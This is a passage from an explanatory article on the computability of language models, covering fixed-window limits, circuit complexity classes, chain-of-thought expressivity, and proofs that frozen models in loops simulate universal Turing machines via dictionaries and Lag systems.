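The 2022 definition sets no limit on the number of model calls. A cascade "supports arbitrary control flow and recursion" because the program around the model is written in Python. The program can repeat a step until the model's output meets some condition, or call itself on smaller pieces of a problem, as in Khot and colleagues' method for reversing lists. It can also store any amount of text between calls and select which part to put into the next prompt. The number of calls can therefore grow with the input, which is necessary for a model with a fixed context window to process inputs of any length.

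Designers can choose how much of the work the program does. *LLM-as-Code* (2026) proposes writing an agent's workflow in ordinary code and calling the model only for steps that need reasoning, so that the software enforces the rules and doesn't rely on the model to follow them. This helps reliability, but it makes the model's contribution harder to isolate, since Python can run any algorithm without a language model. Schuurmans, who cites cascades as one of the inspirations for his question, therefore limited the code between the model and its memory to what a finite automaton can do.

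## What can a model compute without an external loop?

What a model can compute without an external loop depends on whether its context window grows with the input. A fixed system, in which one model with one window size handles inputs of every length, is no stronger than a finite automaton. In a scaling family, where the window does grow, a model that writes a long enough chain of thought can run any algorithm.

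### A fixed window

When a text outgrows the context window, the simplest way to manage context is to keep only the latest N tokens in a sliding window. Each time a new token enters, either from the input or from the model's own output, the oldest token is permanently dropped.

A short argument shows how little such a system can do in principle:

1. With a vocabulary of V tokens (including padding), the window can hold V^N different texts, which is a finite number.
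2. Under greedy decoding, the model's next token depends only on the text in the window.
3. The next contents of the window therefore depend only on its present contents and on the input token that arrives, if one does.

A model with a fixed context window is a finite automaton with one state for each possible text in the window. However well it is trained, it cannot check whether brackets balance or whether two strings are equal when the input can be any length. Chain of thought does not remove this limit, because the written steps occupy the same window and drop out of it like any other text. Cui and colleagues point out that a model with constant memory has the same limit even if its decoding rule can choose among several tokens, so their analysis covers more than greedy decoding.

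*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) proves the equivalence in both directions, so the limit is exact. A model needs a window of only two tokens to simulate any finite automaton. Its vocabulary consists of the automaton's states and input symbols. The window holds the current state and the next symbol, and the model writes the new state. For example, a model tracking whether it has read an even or odd number of 1s writes "odd" when the window holds "even" and "1". Cui and colleagues prove that a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, can implement any such mapping from state and symbol to new state.

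How soon the limit matters depends on the task. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) gives 256,000 tokens as an example of a real window. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that allows about 10^1,202,936 different texts, compared with roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Doubling the window squares the number of texts. A model that checks brackets could keep a running count in its window, and a count with a few hundred digits would cover any text that could ever exist, so the limit doesn't matter in practice for counting.

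Comparing two strings, by contrast, requires the system to store the whole first string while it reads the second. A window of 256,000 tokens can hold about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Longer strings outnumber the possible windows, so the system can't distinguish some of them, just as a finite automaton can't distinguish some long rows of brackets. Half a megabyte is about the length of a novel in plain text, and ordinary software routinely compares much larger files.

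A laptop with a fixed amount of memory is also a finite automaton, but one can add storage to it. A sliding-window system can't be extended this way, because the window is its only storage and the model fixes the window's size.

The argument assumes that dropped tokens cannot be recovered. If software outside the model stores them and brings some back later, the stored text is part of the system's state, and the number of possible states is no longer bounded. Several loop designs discussed later rely on this.

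### Circuits as a yardstick

The fixed-system result puts a model with chain of thought and a model without it in the same class. To compare the two, complexity theorists instead let the window grow so that the whole input and everything the model writes always fit. They usually let the precision of the arithmetic grow too, but only to about log n bits for an input of n tokens, which is just enough to number the positions in the text. The number of layers stays fixed. Cui and colleagues object that such results describe a series of models rather than any single model, which a later section discusses.

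We can measure what a model computes without an external loop by comparing it to a Boolean circuit, a network of logic gates without loops. Bits go in, each gate computes a simple function such as AND, OR or NOT, and the last gate gives the answer. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the answer, which is the running time if each gate computes as soon as its inputs are ready. Each circuit handles inputs of one length, so a problem needs a family of circuits, one for each length.

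*TC0* is the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and polynomial size can solve, where a gate may take any number of inputs and may be a majority gate, which outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1. Parity is in TC0. Adding constant inputs to a majority gate lets it test whether at least k of the bits are 1, and one level of gates can run this test for every k at once. The number of 1s is odd if, for some odd k, the test for k succeeds and the test for k + 1 fails. A few more levels can check this for a string of any length. Multiplying, dividing and sorting numbers are also in TC0.

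*NC1* is the class of problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve when each gate takes at most two inputs and the depth grows in proportion to log n. It contains every problem a finite automaton can solve. For example, suppose the input lists n shuffles of five cups in a row, and the circuit must decide whether the cups end up in their original order. It can combine the first shuffle with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, then keep combining the results in pairs until one shuffle remains, so a million shuffles take 20 rounds.

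Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, and most researchers believe that NC1 contains problems outside TC0. The cup problem is the standard test case. David Barrington proved in 1986 that it is as hard as any problem in NC1, so if TC0 circuits could solve it, the two classes would be the same.

### One pass through the model

A transformer passes text through a fixed number of layers. In each layer, attention gives every position a weighted average of information from itself and earlier positions, and a small network then transforms the result at each position separately. The layer processes all positions in parallel. TC0 circuits can average n numbers of about log n bits and do the other arithmetic, so a constant-depth circuit can compute one layer, and therefore any fixed number of layers.

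A model that has to answer immediately can therefore solve only problems in TC0, so it cannot solve the cup problem at every length unless TC0 equals NC1. The number of layers limits how many steps the model can perform in sequence, and that number does not grow with the length of the input.

This describes growth and does not explain every failure of a real model. If each layer could do one round of pairing, 40 layers could handle 2^40 shuffles, about a trillion. So a model that fails on a few dozen has usually not learned the parallel method.

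The assumption about precision matters too. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove that with a constant number of bits a single pass stays within AC0, which is TC0 without the majority gates, and so cannot compute parity. Their practical example of low precision is Llama 2, an open model from Meta. It reads 4,096 tokens but uses a 16-bit number format with no value between 256 and 258, so it cannot give exactly equal weight to 257 tokens.

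### What each written token adds

Chain of thought raises the limit on sequential computation because each token the model writes starts a new pass through all the layers, and that pass can use the results of earlier ones. In the cup problem, the model can write down the arrangement after each shuffle, so each step needs only the last arrangement and the next shuffle, however long the list is. A model with L layers that writes T tokens can do about L × T steps in sequence, and T can grow with the input.

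The tokens help because they carry intermediate results. In the 2022 paper that introduced chain-of-thought prompting, asking a model to write a row of dots as long as the reasoning would have been worked no better than asking it to answer directly. Li and colleagues cite that result as support for their explanation.

Feng, Zhang and colleagues showed in 2023 that chain of thought lets transformers solve particular problems, including one in modular arithmetic, that they probably cannot solve without it. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, then worked out how the gain depends on the number of tokens. Write TIME(t) for the problems that a Turing machine can solve in about t steps, SPACE(t) for those it can solve with about t cells of tape, and CoT(t) for those that some transformer can solve by writing about t tokens before its answer.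 For t at least as large as log n, their result is

TIME(t) ⊆ CoT(t) ⊆ SPACE(t)

where ⊆ means "is contained in". They also prove that a Turing machine can simulate the transformer in roughly t² + n² steps. The table combines their results with those of Li and colleagues and gives the picture for a transformer with about log n bits of precision.

| Tokens written before the answer | Problems the model can solve | Source of the result |
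|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Earlier work, including Merrill and Sabharwal's |
| About log n | Still only problems in TC0 | Li and colleagues |
| About n | Everything a finite automaton or a Turing machine can do in about n steps, and nothing that needs more than about n cells of memory | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P | Merrill and Sabharwal |

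A short chain, as in the second row, adds nothing because a circuit can try every possible chain at once. With a two-token vocabulary and an input of a million tokens, a chain of 20 tokens has about a million possible versions. A circuit can check them all in parallel, keep the one in which every token is what the model would have written, and output its answer. A chain of n tokens has 2^n versions, which is too many for a polynomial-size circuit.

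### Why a polynomial number of tokens gives exactly P

To show that the model can solve everything in P, Merrill and Sabharwal have it write a Turing machine's run into its own context, with one token for each step. The token records the state the machine enters, the symbol it writes and the direction in which it moves. The model never writes out the tape, so it has to work out the symbol in the current cell from the earlier tokens:

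1. It takes the current state from the last token.
2. It adds up all the moves so far to find the cell where the machine now stands.
3. It looks for the most recent earlier step at which the machine stood on that cell. The token for that step contains the symbol now in the cell. If there was no such step, the cell still holds its original input symbol or a blank.
4. It looks up the machine's rule for this state and symbol and writes the next token.

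If a machine writes a 1 on cell 5 at step 12, moves away and returns at step 40, attention has to find the token from step 12. This is the difficult part of the proof because attention computes averages, not sums. Cell 3 appears as 3/10 = 0.3 at the tenth token but as 3/20 = 0.15 at the twentieth, so the numbers differ even though the cell is the same.

Merrill and Sabharwal solve this by having the model also compute 1/10 and 1/20. The lists (0.3, 0.1, −0.3, −0.1) and (0.15, 0.05, −0.15, −0.05) differ only in scale. Layer normalisation, a standard operation in transformers, rescales them to the same magnitude, which makes them identical. Attention can then match the two positions.

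The other direction, that the model can't solve any problem outside P, is easier to prove. An ordinary computer can simulate the model token by token. For each of the n + t tokens, the computer goes through at most n + t earlier ones, which takes polynomial time if t is polynomial in n.

The construction uses an idealised form of attention and a slightly unusual version of layer normalisation. It shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them. The model would also have to write a billion tokens to run an algorithm that takes n³ steps on an input of 1,000 tokens.

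Transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the number of tokens is unlimited, and Kolaitis and Sengupta list several proofs of this. Chain of thought is therefore already computationally universal in a scaling family, so an external loop can extend the set of computable functions only for a fixed system.

### Serial problems

Li and colleagues prove a similar result with circuits. A transformer can evaluate a circuit of T gates by writing about T tokens, one for each gate's output. To write each token, the model looks up the two earlier values that feed the gate and combines them. The model's position encodings store the circuit's wiring, so each input length needs a different model. In Merrill and Sabharwal's proof, the same weights work for all lengths, and only the context window and the precision grow.

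A written chain of thought is a slow way to do work that could run in parallel. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) shows that the number of tokens in the chain follows the number of gates in a circuit that does the task. A model that passes its internal vectors from one round to the next, without turning them into words, needs only as many rounds as the circuit has levels. For a million cup shuffles, such a model needs about 20 rounds, up to a constant factor, while a chain of thought that follows the shuffles one at a time writes about a million arrangements.

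Li and colleagues tested the theory by training small transformers from scratch on four tasks. Modular addition, such as adding a list of numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, has a fast parallel solution. The other three tasks, which probably have no such solution, were the cup problem, repeatedly squaring a number (keeping only the remainder each time), and computing the output of a logic circuit.

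One group of models learned to give the answer directly, and another learned to write out the intermediate results first. A third group answered directly but received the intermediate results as additional training targets. This third group tested the objection that chain of thought helps only because it gives the model more information to learn from.

On the three serial tasks, the models that wrote out their steps did much better than both other groups, especially when they had few layers. On the cup problem, models without a chain mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, the same as guessing among five cups. With a chain, a single-layer model could learn repeated squaring. On modular addition, even shallow models did well at moderate lengths with only the additional targets. These results fit the theory, but the networks were small and trained on one task at a time.

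*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) examines whether models learn the step-by-step method and keep to it. It proves that a one-layer transformer can learn to track a sequence of shuffles by ordinary training. After training on short sequences, the model could handle only sequences up to a constant factor longer. Letting the model label longer problems itself and then training it on those got around this limit, doubling the length it could handle in each round.

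In *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler (2026) gave 116 randomly generated Turing machines to four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models had to explain and carry out one step of the machine at a time, and a program stopped the run at the first mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, but its accuracy was below 25% from 60 steps onward. Google and OpenAI have since released stronger models, so this figure may not apply to their latest ones.

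### Which of these gains are proved

The claim that a single pass cannot solve the cup problem at every length depends on TC0 differing from NC1. The claim that a polynomial-length chain of thought solves more problems than a single pass needs only the weaker assumption that TC0 differs from P. Both assumptions are widely believed, but the literature up to August 2026 records no proof of either. That month, Kolaitis and Sengupta still listed whether TC0 equals P as an open question.

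According to *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026), nobody has proved that any specific problem is beyond TC0 circuits deeper than a small constant. The proofs of VP ≠ VNP do not settle the question for TC0, because they concern circuits that add and multiply to compute polynomials, as Lowengrub (2026) explains in *Understanding the VP ≠ VNP Proof*.

Chain of thought provably extends what a constant-precision transformer can compute. Parity is outside AC0, so such a model cannot compute it in a single pass on long inputs, but it can by writing about n tokens, where n is the input length. P and EXPTIME are provably different, so there are problems in EXPTIME that no transformer with a polynomial-length chain of thought can solve. An external loop that solved all of EXPTIME while the model kept to a polynomial window would therefore provably extend what the model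 can compute.

### Where least-to-most prompting belongs

These definitions are enough to classify least-to-most prompting, although the classification is an inference, not a theorem from the papers. Viriyasuthee mentions the method among those that solve problems with a smaller context, but in the version Zhou and colleagues published, the prompt grows with each call.

The published method has no rule for a prompt that outgrows the window, so for the fixed system we assume that the software keeps only the latest N tokens, where N is the window size. The controller also stores the list of subproblems, but the model wrote that list in a single call. If the call's output has to fit in the window, the list has at most N tokens, and the controller needs only a bounded amount of memory to store it and keep its place. Because the controller's memory and the window are both bounded, the system has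 finitely many states.

The controller sends the original question again at the end, but this does not help either, because a finite automaton that can reread its input recognises no more languages than one that reads it once. Least-to-most prompting with a fixed window therefore remains a finite automaton, even though it is an external loop.

In a scaling family with a polynomial budget, least-to-most prompting makes polynomially many calls. An ordinary computer can simulate each call in polynomial time, and the controller only copies text, so every problem the method can solve is in P. Chain of thought can already solve those problems. The model could also do the controller's job by writing each subproblem into its own chain before solving it, as in the single-pass version that Zhou and colleagues used for school mathematics problems.

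A transformer with a long enough chain of thought could, in principle, already solve SCAN and the last-letter task, so the large gains on both tasks are gains in reliability.

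## Can a frozen language model in a loop run any algorithm?

Without a loop, a model with a fixed context window is a finite automaton. Inside a suitable loop, the same model can run any algorithm, provided that memory and time are unlimited. Schuurmans proved this in 2023 for one Google model, and he and his co-authors later proved it for other models with a simpler loop. Their proofs apply to models that companies had already trained, with the weights unchanged, whereas the proofs about chain of thought show only that suitable weights exist.

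Each proof starts with a machine that can run every algorithm and has a short table of rules, then constructs a loop in which model calls apply those rules. It verifies that the model gets every rule right and concludes that the loop will imitate the machine for as long as it runs.

### A universal machine with 15 states

An ordinary Turing machine does one job, which its rule table fixes. Turing showed in 1936 that a single machine can do the jobs of all the others. This universal Turing machine starts with an encoded description of another machine and that machine's input on its tape, and it imitates the other machine step by step. A laptop works on the same principle, running different programs from memory on the same processor.

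If a language model can apply the rules of one universal machine, it can run any algorithm, so there is no need to test it on each one separately. A universal machine with a shorter rule table requires less testing.

Claude Shannon asked in 1956 how small a universal machine can be, and researchers have since found very small ones. Schuurmans chose U15,2, which has 15 states, named A to O, and two tape symbols, 0 and 1. Neary and Woods (2009), in *Four Small Universal Turing Machines*, presented it as the smallest known universal machine with two symbols. Its whole rule table fits in 15 lines:

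| State | If the current cell holds 0 | If the current cell holds 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 0, right, B | write 1, right, A |
| B | write 1, right, C | write 1, right, A |
| C | write 0, left, G | write 0, left, E |
| D | write 0, left, F | write 1, left, E |
| E | write 1, right, A | write 1, left, D |
| F | write 1, left, D | write 1, left, D |
| G | write 0, left, H | write 1, left, G |
| H | write 1, left, I | write 1, left, G |
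| I | write 0, right, A | write 1, left, J |
| J | write 1, left, K | halt |
| K | write 0, right, L | write 1, right, N |
| L | write 0, right, M | write 1, right, L |
| M | write 0, left, B | write 1, right, L |
| N | write 0, left, C | write 0, right, O |
| O | write 0, right, N | write 1, right, N |

The first entry means that in state A, reading a 0, the machine writes 0, moves one cell to the right and enters state B. The machine starts in state A, treats empty cells as 0, and stops when it reads a 1 in state J. The table is the same for every algorithm, because the algorithm is written on the tape.

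### A language model as the processor

Schuurmans used Flan-U-PaLM 540B, a model with 540 billion weights that Google had trained to follow instructions. Around it he built a stored-instruction computer, the design that John von Neumann described in 1945, which keeps the program in the same memory as the data. The model takes the place of the processor, and a dictionary of named entries takes the place of the memory chips:

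- The entries "0", "1", "2" and so on hold the cells of the tape.
- "i" holds the number of the current cell.
- "A" to "O" hold 15 prompts, one for each state of U15,2.
- "boot" holds a set of worked examples that goes at the top of every prompt.
- "op" holds the prompt for the next cycle.

Before each call, the controller replaces `@[name]` in the prompt with the contents of the named entry. After the call, it does the same for `%[name]` in the output. It also stores assignments, and it adds to or subtracts from a stored number where the output contains `+=` or `-=`.

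All of this has to stay within what a finite automaton can do, or the proof would depend on the controller's own computing power. Regular expressions, which are patterns for finding text, meet this condition, and so does addition, which works digit by digit with a carry. Unlimited nesting of placeholders would require more than a finite automaton, so his prompts never nest them more than two deep.

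### One step in full

Suppose the machine is in state A and the head is at cell 7, which holds a 0. According to the table, it must write 0, move right and enter state B. In the dictionary, "i" is 7, "7" is 0, and "op" holds the prompt for state A.

After the worked examples, this prompt has three lines. The first gives the action for a cell that holds 0:

`result = " op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1 "`

The next line replaces that action with a different one if the cell holds 1:

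`if @[@[i]]==1 then result = " op="%[A]" %[i]="1" i+=1 "`

The last line is `$result`, which asks for the final value of "result". One cycle then goes as follows:

1. **Substitution.** The controller fetches the prompt from "op" and fills in the placeholders. Its pattern accepts only a plain name between the brackets, so in `@[@[i]]` it has to start with the inner placeholder. `@[i]` becomes 7, which leaves `@[7]`, and that becomes 0. The condition in the prompt now reads `0==1`.
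2. **Model call.** The controller sends the prompt to the model. Since 0 does not equal 1, the first action stands, and the model returns `" op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1 "`.
3. **Parsing.** The controller replaces `%[B]` in this output with the whole prompt for state B, and `%[i]` with 7. The output now assigns a prompt to "op" and a 0 to "7", and adds 1 to "i".
4. **Memory update.** The controller stores the prompt for state B under "op", writes 0 into cell 7 and raises "i" from 7 to 8.

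The dictionary now describes a machine in state B with its head on cell 8 and a 0 in cell 7, as the table requires. If cell 7 had held a 1, the condition would have been `1==1`, and the correct output would have been the action from the second line, which writes 1 and stays in state A. If the machine reads a 1 in state J, the model assigns "halt" to "op", and the loop ends.

### Why 29 checks are enough

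A computation can take any number of steps, so showing that one step is correct is not enough. Schuurmans used induction to prove that at the start of every cycle, the numbered entries match the tape of U15,2, "i" matches the position of its head, and "op" holds the prompt for its current state. He showed that this is true at the start and that each cycle keeps it true.

This is true of the first cycle because the dictionary starts with the right tape, position and prompt for state A. If it is true of one cycle and the model returns the correct text, the memory update makes it true of the next. The loop therefore simulates U15,2 through any computation, as long as the model correctly answers every prompt it could receive.

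There are 29 such prompts. Fifteen states and two symbols give 30 combinations, but state F does the same thing for both symbols, so it needs only one prompt. Schuurmans sent all 29 to the model and printed the results, which were all correct. Because greedy decoding is deterministic, one test of each prompt is enough. By the Church–Turing thesis, a system that can imitate a universal Turing machine can run any algorithm.

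The number of prompts stays at 29 because each prompt contains only the fixed examples, the instructions for one state, and one symbol from the tape. The rest of the tape stays in the dictionary, and the prompt never includes the cell number. The model copies out the placeholder `%[i]` and the text `i+=1`, and the controller turns them into a position. If the prompt included the cell number, the model would have to handle infinitely many prompts, and the number would eventually outgrow the context window. The parity loop, which has four possible prompts, relies on the same idea.

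Least-to-most prompting offers no such guarantee. Its prompts contain the problem and a growing record of earlier answers, so in the last-letter task every new list of words produces new prompts, and the number of possible lists has no limit. Even a controller that sent only the latest answer and the next word would need a new prompt for every possible answer, and the answers grow by one letter per word. Zhou and colleagues tested a sample of lists and reported the percentage solved, but no finite set of tests covers every case.

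### Getting the model to follow the rules

Schuurmans described the model's behaviour as brittle. Some of the models he tried did not work at all, and the prompts took effort to design. The terse notation is hard for people to read, but the model seemed to need compact prompts to give correct results.

Conditional instructions caused the most trouble. Schuurmans could not get the model to reliably follow instructions of the form "if this, then do one thing, else do another", so each prompt gives the action for 0 as the default and then overrides it with a single "if".

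The same problem affected the choice of machine. U6,4, another machine from the 2009 paper by Neary and Woods, has six states and four symbols, so its table has 24 entries instead of 30. But four symbols require three conditions in each prompt, and Schuurmans got it to work only by adding states that split up the conditions.

He had also tried Rule 110, a row of cells that update according to their neighbours. Rule 110 can run any algorithm, but only if an endless repeating pattern fills the row at the start. He found U15,2 more convincing because it needs only a finite amount of text on its tape.

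The worked examples at the top of each prompt also helped the model a lot. Each of the 13 examples is identical to one of the 29 test cases, with the correct answer attached. They cover both symbols for states A, B, C, D, J and K, and state N reading a 1. In these cases, including the step worked through above, the model could copy the answer from the prompt. In the other 16, it had to apply the same pattern to new values. This does not affect the proof, which requires only that the outputs be correct, but it makes the 29 checks weak evidence that the model could follow conditions in general.

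### Lag systems: a string instead of a dictionary

The controller in this design finds placeholders, parses assignments and keeps track of positions. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, regarded this as a weakness because the controller does some of the computing. They replaced the dictionary and the parsers with a single string of text, using a Lag system, a model of computation that Hao Wang introduced in 1963.

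A Lag system consists of a string and a list of rules. At each step it does three things:

1. It reads the first few symbols of the string and finds the rule for them.
2. It appends the output of that rule to the end of the string.
3. It deletes the first symbol.

A language model can work in the same way if the software around it manages the context window differently. The window starts at the front of the string, rather than following the end of the text as an ordinary sliding window does. The model's output goes to the far end, which may be well outside the window, and the window then moves forward by one symbol. The model therefore reads every symbol before it leaves the window, and will later reread whatever it copies to the end. The string acts as the memory, and the software only has to store it and move the window.

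A tiny Lag system shows how such a system can update information in its string. Its symbols are letters, one of which has a mark, written here as an asterisk. The rules read two symbols at a time:

- If neither symbol has the mark, append the first one unchanged.
- If the second symbol has the mark, append the first one with a mark.
- If the first symbol has the mark, append it without the mark.

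Starting from the string a b c* d, the system goes through these steps:

| Step | String | Symbols read | Symbol appended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a b c* d | a b | a |
| 2 | b c* d a | b c* | b* |
| 3 | c* d a b* | c* d | c |
| 4 | d a b* c | d a | d |
| Result | a b* c d | | |

After four steps the letters are back in their original order, and the mark has moved from c to b. If the letters are the cells of a tape and the mark is the head of a Turing machine, the head has moved one cell to the left.

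The 2024 proof starts from these rules. In the full construction, each symbol of the Lag system combines the content of a tape cell, the state of the Turing machine if its head is on that cell, and a control mark that helps carry out moves. A special symbol, #, marks the end of the tape. Further rules update the cell's content and the state according to the Turing machine's transition table. A step to the left takes two passes around the string, or 2n model calls for a string of n symbols.

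### Why a step to the right costs so much more

In step 2 of the example, b is at the front and the marked c is next to it in the window. The system can pass the mark from c to b because it is about to append b. It cannot pass the mark from c to d in the same way, because when d reaches the front, c has already gone to the back of the string and nothing in the window shows that c had the mark.

Marks can therefore travel only to the left. To reach the cell on its right, the head has to go left all the way round the string, and the rules need a way to stop it there.

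Schuurmans and colleagues solved this with several marks. One stays on the starting cell, a fast mark circles the string to the left, and a slow mark moves one position each time the fast one completes a circuit. The slow mark stops when it reaches the cell just to the right of the starting cell. It then appears in the window together with the starting cell's mark, which triggers a rule that sends a final signal round the string. When the signal reaches the slow mark, that cell becomes the new position of the head.

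The whole procedure takes n(n − 1)² + 3n model calls, or roughly n³, where n is the length of the string. The dictionary version needs one call per step, regardless of the length of the tape.

| Symbols in the string | Dictionary version, calls per step | Lag system, calls per step to the left | Lag system, calls per step to the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 840 |
| 100 | 1 | 200 | 980,400 |
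| 1,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 998,004,000 |

Nearly half of the entries in the table of U15,2 move the head to the right, so a simulation cannot avoid these computation-heavy steps. The string must hold both an encoded program and its data, so it will rarely be short.

The cubic overhead comes from this construction, and other systems that use a string as a queue can avoid it. In *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*, Li and Wang (2025) designed a transformer whose window covers the whole queue, and the number of calls it needs per simulated step grows only in proportion to the length of the tape. But they chose its weights for this purpose, so their result does not apply to existing models.

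### Why some rules append two symbols

If every rule appends one symbol and deletes one, the string never gets longer, so the system has only as much memory as it started with, like a Turing machine that cannot leave the cells of its input. Such a machine can still do a lot, such as compare two strings of any length, but it cannot run algorithms that need more memory than their input takes up.

Adding blank cells in advance would not help in general, because no method can work out, for every algorithm, how many cells it will need before it stops. We could use such a method to determine whether a given algorithm ever stops, by running the algorithm within that space until it either finished or returned to an earlier state. Turing proved that no general method can determine this.

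So the string must be able to grow. In the 2024 construction, it grows when the head moves onto the # at the end of the tape. The rule for this case appends two symbols: a blank cell that carries the head, and a new # after it. This makes the string one symbol longer and gives the Turing machine a new cell.

To make this possible without any new ability in the model, the software lets the model write until it produces its usual end token, then discards that token and adds the rest of the output to the string.

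### From 2,027 rules to 1,857

For U15,2, the construction gave a Lag system with 262 symbols and 2,027 rules, 16 of which append two symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues tested it on Google's publicly released Gemini 1.5 Pro. They wrote each symbol as a pair of tokens instead of a triple, to avoid cluttering the prompts with brackets and commas.

Each call contained a fixed system prompt listing all the rules, followed by the two symbols at the front of the string. The model had to find that pair in the list and write out the corresponding output. After some experimentation, the researchers found a system prompt with which the model applied all 2,027 rules correctly. The rest of the argument is the same as for the dictionary. Only finitely many prompts can occur and the model answers each correctly, so by induction the string always matches that of the Lag system.

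Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, reduced the system to 1,857 rules over 249 symbols. Fourteen of the rules append two symbols, because the table of U15,2 lets the machine enter seven states by moving right (A, B, C, L, M, N and O), and for each of them the symbol after the #, which is the first cell of the tape, can be 0 or 1.

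They also changed the model. They had repeated the check on a later version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, but Google retired it, so outsiders could no longer verify the result. The new proof uses a version of Llama 4, whose weights Meta has published, so anyone with enough hardware can rerun the check.

An automated search found the system prompt by starting from a plain-language description of the task and repeatedly revising it in response to the rules the model got wrong. With the final prompt, Llama 4 applied all 1,857 rules correctly. The paper also proves a similar result for small networks with random, untrained weights, which translate the symbols through a learned code and need no system prompt.

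### What the proofs assume, and what they cost

The proofs depend on the model always giving the same output for the same prompt, so the researchers used greedy decoding and, in the later papers, also fixed the random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices. If the model sampled its answers, a prompt that gave the right output in the test could give a wrong one later, and the induction would fail. The checks also apply only to the model version that the researchers tested, so they would no longer be valid if the provider updated the model under the same name.

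The proofs also need memory that can grow without limit, either as entries in the dictionary or as length of the string.

The number of steps is a more serious practical obstacle, because U15,2 runs algorithms slowly. It simulates a simpler string-rewriting system, which in turn simulates the Turing machine one wants to run. Neary and Woods (2011) show in *The complexity of small universal Turing machines* that when an ordinary Turing machine takes t steps, U15,2 takes a number of steps that grows no faster than t⁶.

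Ignoring constant factors, a computation of 1,000 steps could need up to 10^18 steps on U15,2. The dictionary version makes one model call per step, so 10^18 steps would take about 32 million years at a thousand calls per second. The Lag system would need many more calls.

The survey by Neary and Woods describes larger universal machines that need only about t² steps, which would cut the same example to a million calls, or about 17 minutes. But their tables have more states or symbols, so the model would have more rules to get right, and Schuurmans had trouble with any prompt that needed more than one condition.

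One could also skip the universal machine and write prompts for the rule table of the machine one wants to run. In the dictionary version this would take one call per step, or 1,000 calls in the example. But then the check would cover only that machine, and every new algorithm would need its own prompts and tests.

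## Does the power come from the model or from the machinery around it?

The proofs that a frozen model in a loop can run any algorithm apply to the whole system of model, controller and memory. Researchers disagree about which part this power comes from.

If the controller can run arbitrary code, as in a chatbot that can execute Python programs, the system is computationally universal whatever model it contains. Cui and colleagues call such systems trivially powerful for this reason. The question of where the power comes from is only interesting if some rule stops the controller from doing the computation itself.

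### What a restricted controller can do alone

Schuurmans limited his controller to what a finite automaton can do. But the controller also works on a dictionary that can grow without limit, and a finite automaton that can read, write and move along an unbounded memory is a Turing machine. The restriction therefore leaves open whether the controller and the dictionary could have done the computation without the model.

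The controller could select the action itself after a small change to the stored text. In the original design, each state has one prompt containing two possible actions, and the model picks the one that fits the symbol in the current cell. The dictionary could instead store each action under its own name, with "A0" holding the action for state A and symbol 0, which is `op="%[B]" %[i]="0" i+=1`, and "A1" holding the action for state A and symbol 1. The whole prompt for state A could then be `@[A@[@[i]]]`. If the head is at cell 7 and that cell holds a 0, the controller turns this into `@[A@[7]]`, then `@[A0]`, and then the text of that action. The model only has to return its prompt unchanged, which a one-line program can do.

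This variant is an illustration and does not come from the paper. It nests placeholders three deep instead of two, but the depth is still fixed, so a finite automaton can still do the parsing. In the system Schuurmans built, the model made the choice in every cycle. His result shows that an existing model can serve as the processor of a universal computer, but not that the universality comes from the model.

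The later Lag-system design, whose memory is a single string, separates the model's role from the software's more clearly. The software moves symbols without comparing them, so the model has to supply every rule. If we replaced the model with a function that always returned the first symbol it read, the string would circulate forever without changing.

Even there, a table with 1,857 rows could replace the model. Cui and colleagues show how a transformer can act as such a table for rules that turn two symbols into one. Two attention heads recover the two symbols, a layer with one unit for each possible pair identifies the pair, and the output layer produces the matching symbol. With the 249 symbols of the smaller Lag system, the layer that identifies pairs would need 62,001 units.

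### One model, or a new one for every length?

Cui and colleagues argue that most theoretical papers focus on the transformer and overlook the rule that selects its input. They describe a deployed language model as a system (T, D, C). T is the transformer, with fixed weights, fixed precision and a window of N tokens. D is a deterministic decoding rule. C is the context manager, which stores a text r of any length and selects the tokens that T receives.

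The text r starts out as the input. Each step t then consists of three operations:

w(t) = C_w(r(t))

x(t+1) = D(T(w(t)))

r(t+1) = C_r(x(t+1), r(t))

The context manager first uses C_w to build a window w from the stored text r. The transformer and the decoding rule turn w into one new token x. The context manager then uses C_r to update r with x. In the parity loop, for example, r contains the bit string, the current position and the parity so far. C_w builds a prompt from the parity and the next bit, and C_r stores the model's answer and advances the position by one.

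A universal system must handle inputs of any length, so some part of it must be able to grow. On their conference poster, Cui and colleagues treat "where the unboundedness comes from" as the key question. In a system (T, D, C), T and D always map N tokens to one token, so only the text that C stores can grow.

In the fixed-system regime, a class of systems is Turing complete if, for every computable function, it contains one system that computes the function on inputs of every length. The scaling-family regime requires only a suitable transformer for each input length, with a larger window or higher precision for longer inputs.

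Cui and colleagues compare a scaling family to Boolean circuits. John Savage showed in 1972 that if a Turing machine can solve a problem in T(n) steps, then for every n, a circuit with about T(n)² gates can solve it for inputs of length n. No single circuit is universal, because each handles only one input length.

Circuit families can be misleading, because one can exist for a question that no algorithm can answer in general. A standard example from complexity theory, which is not in their paper, is the question of whether a computer program ever stops. Suppose all programs are numbered, and the input for program n is a row of n ones. There is only one such input of each length, so for each length, either a circuit that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" is correct. These trivial circuits form a family that answers the question for every program, but no algorithm can find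 out which circuit belongs to which length.

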